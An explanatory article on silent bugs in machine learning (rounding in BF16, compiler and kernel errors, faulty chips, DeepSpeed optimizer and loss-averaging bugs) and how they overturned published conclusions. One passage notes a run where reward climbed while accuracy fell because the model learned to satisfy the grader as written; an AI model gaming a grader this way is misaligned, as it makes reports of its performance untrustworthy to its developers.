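# Silent numerical and infrastructure bugs that invalidate machine learning conclusions

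## What a silent bug is and how it reaches a conclusion

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs to work out how much text a language model of a given size should learn from. The fit implied about 70 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter (adjustable number in the model). The fitting program finished without an error message, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that it had stopped too early, and that a completed search for the best fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

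A silent bug is a fault that produces wrong results without a crash, an error message or any other visible symptom. In this case, the program averaged the errors of the fit over the data points instead of adding them up. Averaging does not change which formula fits best, but it makes every quantity in the search hundreds of times smaller, so a search routine that stops when its progress becomes negligible will stop too soon. Stopping early also made the error bars about 50 times too narrow. Correct error bars of that width would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team later confirmed the cause.

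The practical damage was small, because two other methods in the same 2022 paper had already given a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the overall guidance holds. But the bug made the third method disagree with the other two for no evident reason. Besiroglu and colleagues call that disagreement an artifact, meaning a measured effect that comes from the apparatus (code, hardware, test software) and not from what the experiment set out to study.

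Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, give an even simpler case. A user of the TensorFlow library trained a toy model to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it straight back and measured 50%. Because 50% is a plausible accuracy, a user who had not tested the model before saving it would have had no reason to doubt the number. Anyone can recognize a crash without knowing what the program was for, but to recognize a wrong number one has to know the right one, which differs for every function and input. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, say this is why no general test for silent bugs exists. Of the silent bugs they found in the PyTorch library, 74% had survived for more than three years. Andrej Karpathy had already warned in 2019, in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, that a misconfigured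 network will usually train anyway and "silently work a bit worse".

### The layers under a finding

Suppose a team reports that training method A beats training method B by 54 points to 50 on a test of programming tasks. That claim rests on statistics, the averages and error bars that summarize many passes and fails as "54 against 50". Each pass or fail comes from a grader, the code or model that scores an output. The grader works inside a harness, the software that presents the tasks, runs the model's actions and collects the results. The harness sends its prompts to a serving engine, a program such as vLLM or SGLang that runs the finished model to generate text. The training code produced that model by feeding it data, measuring its errors and adjusting its parameters, often across many chips at once. Both the training code and the serving engine pass the heavy arithmetic to kernels, small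 programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip.

A fault at any of these levels can change the 54 or the 50. The researcher who compares A with B has usually written only a small part of the system, and the faults tend to be in the rest. *torchtest2* (2026) examined two small collections of real silent bugs and found most of them outside the model itself, in training loops, data pipelines and frameworks. *Ekka* (2026) reports that the most common symptom in serving engines is fluent text that scores lower on benchmarks than it should.

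Layers also fail in combination. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to check training runs. They stress that different teams write the frameworks and libraries and release them on their own schedules. They cite a study of bugs between such libraries in which half the bugs were discovered in a different library from the one that introduced them. A component can therefore pass all its own tests and still be wrong in a particular run.

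### Numbers with few digits

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that holds the significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number. FP16 and BF16 use 16, which saves memory and time, but they divide those bits differently between the exponent and the fraction.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 256 |
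|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 |

BF16 became the usual training format because of its range. The number 70,000 is too large for FP16, which turns it into infinity, while BF16 stores it as 70,144. But BF16 is less precise than FP16, by a factor of eight according to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025).

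Rounding makes the order of addition matter. In BF16, the next number after 256 is 258, so 256 + 1 lands exactly halfway between two available numbers. The standard rule for ties picks the one whose last stored binary digit is zero, which is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. Adding the ones to each other first gives the correct result, 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Chips reduce this effect, but don't eliminate it, by multiplying BF16 numbers and keeping the running total in FP32. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different answers, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Two kernels that split a long sum differently can both be correct and still disagree in the last digits. Programmers expect such discrepancies and have to set a tolerance for them,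 so a fault that causes errors smaller than the tolerance can go unnoticed.

Rounding can also discard the updates that training makes to a model's parameters. Gao and Gao (2026) calculate in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that BF16 drops any change to a parameter smaller than about 1/256 of its value. Near 0.02, for example, adjacent BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves a parameter there by a millionth per step, a common size in reinforcement learning, the rounded copy stays the same for about 60 steps and then jumps to the next value. On one small model, they found that fewer than 1 in 200 of the rounded parameters changed at each step.

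### What a language model computes

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A formula turns the scores $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the serving engine either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. Then it appends that token and repeats the process. Small numerical differences can change which token it picks. For example, scores of 2.001 and 2.004 both round to 2 in BF16, so the two tokens tie. One changed token early in an answer can change all the text after it.

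A mechanism called attention lets each position in the model use information from other positions. The attention mask determines which earlier tokens each position may read. The mask is needed in training because the model receives a whole text at once and makes a prediction at every position. Without it, the position that has to predict the sixth token could read that token.

The training loss measures how bad the model's predictions were. For each token it is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. The program averages this over many tokens and adjusts the parameters to lower the average. When developers fine-tune a model on example conversations, they usually want it to learn the answers and not the questions, so they use a loss mask to specify which tokens count toward the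 average.

Reinforcement learning replaces the example answers with the model's own. The serving engine generates several answers to a question, a grader gives each a reward, and the training code makes the tokens of the better answers more probable. In the simplest version, each answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and their average is 0.25, so the training code raises the probability of the right answer with weight 0.75 and lowers that of each wrong one with weight 0.25. It then sends the updated parameters to the serving engine and the loop starts again. The mathematics assumes that the model that wrote the answers is the model being trained. In practice, the serving engine and the training code hold separate copies of the model, typically one in FP32 and one in BF16, and the loop keeps running even if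 the copies diverge.

### Three ways a fault breaks an inference

Many bugs do not change a conclusion. If A truly scores 50 and B truly scores 54, and a bug lowers both scores by 6 points, the team will report 44 and 48 and still correctly conclude that B is better. But if the bug is only in the code path that B uses, the scores become 50 and 48, and the team wrongly concludes that A is better.

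Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a silent bug in the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The model was too large for one chip, so the code split each layer across two. Both halves mistakenly drew their random starting values from the same seed, which left them correlated. Earlier experiments with the 3-billion-parameter design had all used the split, so every model being compared had the bug, and the results "made sense". The engineers noticed a problem only when they compared SmolLM3 with its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, which fitted on one chip and so did not have the bug. After about a trillion tokens, the larger model was doing worse. Its architecture and data were also new, and either could have explained the result. The engineers trained the smaller model with and without the split, traced the problem to the split, and restarted the SmolLM3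 run.

Repeating an experiment does not protect against a silent bug, because the runs can agree closely on a wrong result. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) repaired a faulty baseline that a whole line of research had used for comparison. Its average score rose from 48.3 to 54.0, far more than the standard deviation of 0.8 across the unrepaired runs.

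Other faults leave the average score unchanged but add noise, which matters when it is large relative to the effect being measured. Suppose A is truly better than B by 1 point, and scores normally vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. A team that trains each method once will pick the wrong winner about 8% of the time. If a fault raises the standard deviation to 2, that rises to 36%, and the team would need 32 runs of each method instead of 2 for a 1-point difference to equal two standard errors. The added noise also inflates the score of a variant chosen because it scored highest. If the team tries ten variants that give no real improvement and keeps the best, its score will be on average about 3 points above its true level.

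The normal amount of noise depends on the test. In Limozin and colleagues' repaired set-up, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.2 points for the average of six benchmarks, but 1.4 points for one mathematics competition alone. A gain of 1 point would be convincing for the average but close to meaningless for the competition.

The remaining possibility is that the number measures something other than what was intended. This is the hardest to notice, because the comparison is fair and the noise is low. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, with a grader that looks in one particular place. Imagine that 20 tasks in a test of 100 have this defect. Model A can solve 70% of the tasks and saves its files where the grader looks. Model B can solve 80% but saves them elsewhere. A scores 70 and B scores 64 on every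 repetition, because the test partly measures where a model saves its files.

A silent bug can also change which model is being tested. In reinforcement learning, the FP32 copy of the model accumulates small updates that rounding removes from the BF16 copy. Gao and Gao found that the saved FP32 copy can score 12 to 50 points below the BF16 copy that generated the answers during training. If a researcher plots the training curve from one copy and publishes the other, the curve doesn't describe the published model.

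Claims about an absolute level are the most vulnerable to silent bugs, because they involve no comparison in which the error could partly cancel out. If a model can carry out 24% of a set of dangerous tasks and a faulty harness makes a fifth of the tasks impossible, the measured rate is about 19%. The model then passes a safety limit of 20% that it should fail.

### Why the training loss is a poor alarm

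Most people who train a model watch its loss, and a smoothly falling curve reassures them more than it should. Training lowers whatever quantity the program computes, even if it is the wrong one. As Wen and colleagues put it, a falling curve shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives. It does not show whether they are the right tokens, whether the program weights them correctly, or whether the file saved at the end contains the model that learned from them.

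A bug can even make the loss curve look better. Suppose a conversation has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 1.2, and 300 tokens of question and standard instructions, which are easier to predict and average 0.2. If the loss mask correctly excludes the 300 tokens, the reported loss is 1.2. If the mask is missing, the reported loss is 0.45, and much of the training goes into teaching the model to recite instructions. A broken attention mask that lets each position see the token it has to predict would drive the loss close to zero. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, devotes a chapter to a masking bug that "silently kills" fine-tuning.

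The loss can help reveal a bug when there is something to compare it with. SmolLM3's loss curve looked fine by itself for a trillion tokens, and the engineers became suspicious when they compared its benchmark scores with those of the older model at the same stage. When they ran the two versions of the smaller model side by side, the faulty one had a visibly higher loss throughout. Reward curves in reinforcement learning can also look fine when something is wrong, because the model learns to satisfy the grader as written. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

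## Wrong arithmetic in kernels, compilers and chips

In August 2025, a growing number of users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that served the models. One came from a compiler, a program that translates code into chip instructions.

### The token that disappeared

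To write the next token, Claude's serving engine ranks all possible tokens by probability. It keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of those at random. Ranking is slow on Google's TPU chips because a large model spans many chips, and each holds only part of the list. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the k most probable tokens quickly but can make mistakes among the least probable of them. Those mistakes should do little harm, since the engine would rarely draw those tokens.

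In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always pick that token. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's arithmetic units work in FP32, and by default Google's XLA compiler may keep some intermediate results in FP32 to save time. Two steps that should have used the same number could therefore use it at different precisions. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4012, which BF16 stores as about 0.4004. If one step finds the maximum in FP32 and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 value reaches that maximum, the top token is dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

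By August 2025, Anthropic had traced this behaviour to the compiler's default setting. In the last week of the month it deployed sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and it removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiled top-k operation. At certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together) and in certain model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

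The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. XLA compiles a separate program for each input size, so a bug can be present at one batch size and absent at another. (Batch size can also change the last digits of a correct kernel's results, but those differences are tiny.) The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. This is consistent with a compiler bug, because which operations a compiler merges depends on the operations around them, so a tool that reads out an intermediate value can change the compiled program. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary CPU.

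Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests, though its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They switched to an exact top-k operation and did more of the sampling in FP32, which made sampling slightly slower.

The other two faults were simpler. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more misrouted messages than average. Separately, from 25 August, a wrong setting on TPU servers gave high probabilities to tokens that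 should be rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect these faults. Claude often recovered from a single bad token, and the evaluations were too noisy to show a small decline. If misrouting cut the success rate on affected requests from 70% to 50%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by only 0.16 points. At the 16% peak, the average would fall by 3.2 points. Anthropic also did not continuously run quality evaluations on its production systems, the only place where a routing error can show up. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

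The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), did not accept more evaluations as the remedy. He noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug prints the outputs without checking them. His point is a good one, because comparing the approximate top-k with an exact one requires no benchmark. But since the bug depended on the surrounding operations, a test of top-k alone might have passed.

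Users got worse answers while Anthropic's own checks indicated that nothing was wrong. Researchers who tested Claude through Anthropic's service in those weeks could also have published scores that were too low, but no such case appears in the postmortem.

### How a compiler changes results

A machine learning compiler makes a program faster by rewriting it. It merges operations into one kernel, replaces an operation with a faster equivalent, deletes steps that seem to have no effect, and reuses code it compiled earlier. Each rewrite is safe only under certain conditions. For instance, the compiler can safely delete a step only if nothing later depends on it. If the compiler doesn't fully check those conditions, the program can run without an error but compute the wrong result.

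Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied torch.compile, the standard compiler for the PyTorch library. They started with 2,542 reports filed between April 2023 and April 2025, and kept the 116 in which the developers had confirmed a wrong output and established its cause. Six kinds of fault account for 106 of them:

| What the compiler got wrong | Bugs | Typical trigger |
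|---|---|---|
| Changing data in place | 25 | Two variables share memory and the program changes one of them |
| Generating low-level code | 23 | Extreme input values |
| Breaking an operation into simpler ones | 21 | Unusual settings or particular sequences of operations |
| Capturing what the program does | 18 | Program logic outside the mathematical operations |
| Tracking how data lies in memory | 14 | Operations that rearrange the data |
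| Reusing compiled code | 5 | A model whose internal state changes between calls |

The symptoms ranged from enlarged rounding errors to the wrong operation. In one case, the program set PyTorch to replace addition with multiplication, but the compiler ignored the setting, so an input of 3 gave 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 3 × 3 = 9. In another, a model stepped through a stored list and should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 over six calls. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler kept reusing code from an earlier call, an error that a test running the model only once would have missed.

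Most automatic testing tools for compilers run the model only once. Li and colleagues tried five of them on a benchmark of these bugs. Together, the tools found 33.8% of the bugs, but none of those in capturing the program or reusing compiled code.

Li and colleagues also mention a training run of OLMo, an open language model, that failed to converge because of a torch.compile bug. The bug did demonstrable harm, but the failure was easy to notice. A bug that slightly slowed one model's learning in a comparison would be more dangerous.

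The study can't measure how often that happens, because its sample contains only bugs that someone noticed, reported and fixed. There are clearly many more to find. Li and colleagues built a testing tool that found 23 new bugs in torch.compile, 14 of which the PyTorch developers marked as high priority. Lebar (2026), an engineer who has worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, spent more than $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, a toolkit that many compilers use. Many of these bugs made the compiler produce wrong code.

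### A sum that should be zero

Arithmetic can also go badly wrong when the compiler and chip both work as designed. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a fast and widely trusted attention kernel. Training went well for the first 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient, the list of numbers used to update the parameters, grew a thousandfold. The program never crashed or produced an invalid number. The final loss was 1.87, against 1.67 for an otherwise identical run that computed attention in FP32. The 0.2 gap means the model gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average.

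In attention, each position has a query, a list of numbers that the model compares with a similar list, the key, at every position it may read. Each comparison gives a score $s_j$, and the model turns the scores into weights $p_j$ that add up to 1, using the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities. During training, the program works out how much the loss would change if each score rose slightly. This score gradient is

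$$g_j = p_j\,(a_j - \bar a), \qquad \bar a = \sum_j p_j a_j,$$

where $a_j$ measures how the loss responds to the information at position $j$. The $g_j$ must add up to zero, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged and so cannot affect the loss.

The program then computes the gradient for the query as $\alpha \sum_j g_j k_j$, where $k_j$ are the keys and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If all the keys share a component $c$, that component contributes $\alpha c \sum_j g_j$, which is zero. But FlashAttention-3 rounds each $g_j$ to BF16 before multiplying by the keys, and the rounded values may not sum to zero. If they sum to $\rho$, the query gradient contains an error of $\alpha \rho c$.

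Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the keys (65536, 0), (65536, 1), (65536, 2) and (65536, 3). The score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. They sum to zero and the keys all have the same first component, so the first component of the query gradient should be zero. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 8/1024 apart, so the first score gradient rounds to 1, while the other three need no rounding. The sum becomes −3/1024 and, with $\alpha = 1/8$, the first component becomes 1/8 × (−3/1024) × 65,536 = −24. The second component is correct at about −0.126, so the computed gradient is about 190 times too long and nearly perpendicular to the correct one. Adding up the products in FP32 does not help, because the rounding happens before the addition.

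The error is proportional to the part the keys share. If that part were 2 instead of 65,536, the error in the example would be only 0.0007. This is why the problem appears late in training, when keys can become large. In one of the two worst layers, keys reached a typical size of 240, compared with 3 in the run with FP32 attention. Almost every query in that layer also put nearly all its weight on a single key, which made the true gradient so close to zero that the error could easily exceed it. The wrong gradients made the keys grow further, which increased the error.

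To confirm that the kernel was responsible, Chen and colleagues froze the model after 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the attention gradients of only those two layers in FP32. The model's outputs and loss stayed bit-for-bit identical, but the gradient's overall size fell from about 5,350 to 18.

The broken zero sum caused only part of the 0.2 gap. Most of the gap came from a rounding error in an earlier step, which PyTorch developers had identified in 2024. When Chen and colleagues repaired only that step, the run remained stable and its final loss was 0.01 to 0.02 above that of the FP32 run, but the typical error in the affected query gradients was still more than twice the size of the true gradient. Restoring the zero sum as well brought the loss down to that of the FP32 run and added 4.7% to the training time, compared with 33% for their fastest FP32 attention.

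The usual tests would not have caught this, because they use random, well-behaved inputs. On Chen and colleagues' set of artificial test cases, the median error in the query gradient was 0.26% for FlashAttention-3 and 0.22% for the fully repaired kernel, but the worst errors were about 4,800% and 2.5%, respectively.

It is unclear how many other models have this problem. Chen and colleagues trained each version of the 450-million-parameter model only once, and the model had an unusual design without query-key normalization, a common way to stop queries and keys from growing. In smaller models they trained with the standard design, gradients stayed within 1% of the FP32 reference at a normal learning rate. However, kernels from NVIDIA and PyTorch also made errors more than twice as large as the true gradient when given the data from the failed run.

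Diagnoses of training instability are the conclusions most at risk. Researchers usually attribute growing attention scores and late instability to a model's architecture or training method, but a paper that calls one architecture less stable than another could be describing how the two interact with a kernel.

### Chips that miscalculate

A defective chip can give a wrong result even when the code is correct, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021, Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* described a database that was missing files because one processor core computed some nonzero file sizes as zero, and the software skipped files of size zero. On that core, the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ came out as 0 instead of 156, while 1.1⁵² correctly gave 142. The accompanying paper by Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*,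 warns that such errors can take months to debug.

AI developers soon found the same problem in their training runs. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how the start-up Adept investigated a run whose loss suddenly became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). Adept restarted the run from a saved copy, and the NaN came back at a different step. They then made the training deterministic, so that every repetition should have matched exactly, but the NaN still appeared at different steps. Finally, one repetition produced no NaN, only a slightly different loss, which nobody would have noticed without the exact repetitions to compare it with.

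The Adept team found the faulty machine by running the same deterministic job on every machine separately and looking for a different result. This took less than 1,000 seconds. With that machine replaced, the run continued for weeks without a NaN. The chips' error-correcting memory had reported nothing unusual because it protects stored numbers, not the arithmetic.

Adept also explained why some of these errors are hard to detect. In large training runs, each machine computes a gradient from its own share of the data, and the machines then add their gradients together. If one gradient is wrong, every machine receives the same wrong total and makes the same wrong update, so comparing the machines afterwards does not reveal the error.

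Large training runs now encounter these faults routinely. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites Google's estimate that they could affect the training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 confirmed incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. That is about one incident every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of the total, to numerical faults and silent corruption. Engineers discovered some of these only when they evaluated the model.

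Testing chips before use is not enough. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that only a quarter of the faults had appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. They report that standard stress tests catch fewer than 40% of defective GPUs, whereas Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, estimate that diagnostic tools such as NVIDIA's catch about 70%. Both teams found that a fault may depend on the exact numbers a chip is processing. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a known faulty GPU, and the loss differed in only one run.

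Companies have responded by checking chips more often and during real work. Meta (2025) tests its entire fleet every 45 to 60 days. Lei and colleagues check matrix multiplications during training, using the fact that the row sums of a product $AB$ must equal $A$ multiplied by the row sums of $B$. Their system repeats suspicious calculations when a GPU would otherwise be idle, and its checks slow training by 0.86% in total. Zheng and colleagues wait for an anomaly, then give two halves of the cluster identical data and look for the first place where the results differ.

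The demonstrated harm is mostly lost time and damaged training runs. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs started from the same model checkpoint. A defective GPU caused sudden jumps in the loss in some runs, at varying steps, but not in others. They say engineers usually suspect the code or the model first and can spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

Lasting damage to a finished model is harder to establish. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected errors while training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some errors acted like harmless noise, and others caused jumps in the loss or permanently altered the parameters. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes the cumulative effect of permanent chip defects on a model's final behaviour as largely unexplored.

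None of these accounts traces a wrong published finding to a defective chip, and the risk to a typical academic experiment is low. At ByteDance's rate of one incident per two million GPU-hours, a week of training on 64 GPUs has about a 0.5% chance of an incident. But the risk is very uneven, because every fault that Lei and colleagues detected was permanent and recurred on the same GPU. A small lab with such a GPU could get wrong results repeatedly.

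## Errors in the loss, the optimizer and the masks

A training program that computes the wrong quantity can produce a worse model even if the chips and kernels do their arithmetic perfectly. The best-documented example is the faulty baseline that Limozin and colleagues repaired in April 2026. It had one bug in the optimizer, the code that turns gradients into parameter updates, and another in the loss. Several teams had compared their own methods with this baseline and concluded that theirs were better at training models to reason.

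### The case for mixed-policy training

Developers usually teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on worked solutions, often from a stronger model, and then applying reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice at finding its own solutions, which fine-tuning does not, but on its own it teaches the model nothing about problems it never solves. If every answer to a problem earns a reward of 0, the average reward is also 0, so every answer gets a weight of 0.

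Mixed-policy methods try to avoid both problems by combining the two kinds of training in one stage. In LUFFY, for example, the model writes seven answers to each problem, the program adds one solution from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and reinforcement learning uses all eight.

The published results favoured this approach. According to the project's own description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *LUFFY* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.1 on six mathematics tests after fine-tuning alone, 48.2 after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and 50.1 with LUFFY. LUFFY also took 77 hours instead of 130 on eight GPUs. Four other methods, ReLIFT, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT, used the same 46,000 training problems and were also reported to beat the two-stage recipe.

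### One gradient in eight

Each update uses a batch of examples, often more than a GPU can process at once. The program therefore splits the batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the parameters once at the end. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, which take more than 50 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. To save GPU memory, the DeepSpeed library can keep these averages in main memory and run the optimizer on the CPU, but it then has to copy the gradients to main memory too.

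A misplaced line of code made DeepSpeed copy the gradient to the optimizer only after the first micro-batch, so the optimizer never received the gradients that the GPU correctly added up from the rest. LUFFY's published fine-tuning command uses batches of 64 examples on eight GPUs, with one example per micro-batch, so each GPU processes eight micro-batches per update. With the bug, the optimizer would use only 8 of the 64 examples. Over three passes through 46,000 examples, the model would learn from about 17,000 examples, counting repeats, instead of 138,000.

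Training still seemed to work, because eight examples give a noisier estimate of the same gradient and the loss still falls.

DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a code change from September 2024, introduced the copying error while fixing another bug, a micro-batch counter that started at 1 for the first update and at 0 for all later ones. Someone pointed out the error in a comment on that change, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, but it was still there when Limozin submitted this second fix about a year and a half later.

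The same part of DeepSpeed had other bugs of this kind. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes a bug in which the optimizer received only the last gradient. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes one in which each GPU left its last micro-batch out of the average it shared with the others. By the formula given there, this would distort about 11% of the gradient with eight GPUs and eight micro-batches. It is unknown whether either bug changed a published result.

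The copying error affected any program that used DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 1 or 2 (its first two memory-saving levels) with the optimizer on the CPU. Many researchers use DeepSpeed indirectly, and the popular fine-tuning libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and LlamaFactory all offer the affected setup.

### The mean of the means

The other bug concerned how the program averages the loss. Suppose one micro-batch has 100 answer tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, and another has 10 answer tokens with a mean loss of 3.0. The correct mean over all tokens is

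$$\frac{100 \times 1.0 + 10 \times 3.0}{110} \approx 1.18.$$

The faulty program averages the loss within each micro-batch and then averages the two results, which gives (1.0 + 3.0)/2 = 2.0. Each token has a weight of 1/20 in the short micro-batch and 1/200 in the long one, so a token in the short micro-batch counts ten times as much in training.

Here the weights depend on how the program happens to group the answers, not on a decision by the researcher, who could reasonably give every answer equal weight regardless of its length. If both answers are in the same micro-batch, the loss is 1.18, and if they are in different micro-batches or on different GPUs, it is 2.0. Training with the same data and settings on a different number of GPUs can therefore produce a slightly different model.

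Limozin and colleagues trace the error to code written for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Pretraining code packs the text into sequences of equal length, and every token counts towards the loss. If both micro-batches have 4,096 tokens, the mean of their two means equals the mean over all 8,192 tokens, so the error has no effect. In fine-tuning, answers have different lengths and the loss mask excludes the questions, so the micro-batches almost never have the same number of counted tokens and nearly every update is slightly wrong.

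The fix is to add up the losses and the token counts across all micro-batches and GPUs, then divide only once. Daniel and Michael Han described the error publicly in October 2024. Version 4.46 of the Hugging Face Transformers library fixed it, according to *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training multilingual models. The training library verl fixed it in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and LlamaFactory still had it when Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper.

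They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug repaired separately and with both repaired, and compared the results with those from verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one general-knowledge test:

| Fine-tuning program | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| OpenRLHF, loss repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
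| OpenRLHF, optimizer repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer bug clearly caused most of the drop in performance. The evidence on the averaging bug is weaker. Fixing it alone gained 0.8 points, only about one standard error with three runs of each version. Fixing it after fixing the optimizer gained 0.6 points, a little more than two standard errors.

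The optimizer bug shifted the average loss and made the gradient look much smaller than it was, while the averaging bug made the loss fluctuate more. As in the training of SmolLM3, the symptoms became obvious only in comparison with a correct run.

### Which comparisons reversed

The mixed-policy methods themselves trained in verl, so the optimizer bug lowered only the scores of the baseline. Limozin and colleagues repeated the two-stage recipe with correct code. This table compares their results with the published scores of the mixed-policy methods, except for ReLIFT, for which it gives their own rerun because the published results omit one of the tests:

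| Method | Six mathematics tests | Three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| ReLIFT (rerun) | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Correct fine-tuning alone | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Correct fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |

On mathematics, the two-stage recipe went from trailing all five methods to beating them. Fine-tuning alone beat LUFFY and ReLIFT and roughly matched Prefix-RFT. On the general tests, which cover science and other knowledge, SRFT stayed ahead of the two-stage recipe, and fine-tuning alone did worse than every mixed-policy method.

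The comparison of computation also reversed. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the two-stage recipe still scored 55.6 on mathematics and used about 55% as much computation as LUFFY.

The gap was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that had seen less mathematics. On five mathematics tests, the two-stage recipe scored 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method. After fine-tuning, Llama could solve about 60% of the training problems when reinforcement learning began. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never exceeded 30%, so most of its own answers earned no reward.

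The two bugs account for about 5.5 of the 10 points between the old and new baselines. On the five mathematics tests that both teams report, the fine-tuned model in the LUFFY project averaged 44.7. Limozin and colleagues' version averaged 49.3 with both bugs present and 54.8 with both fixed. Differences in hardware, software versions or scoring may account for the remaining gap.

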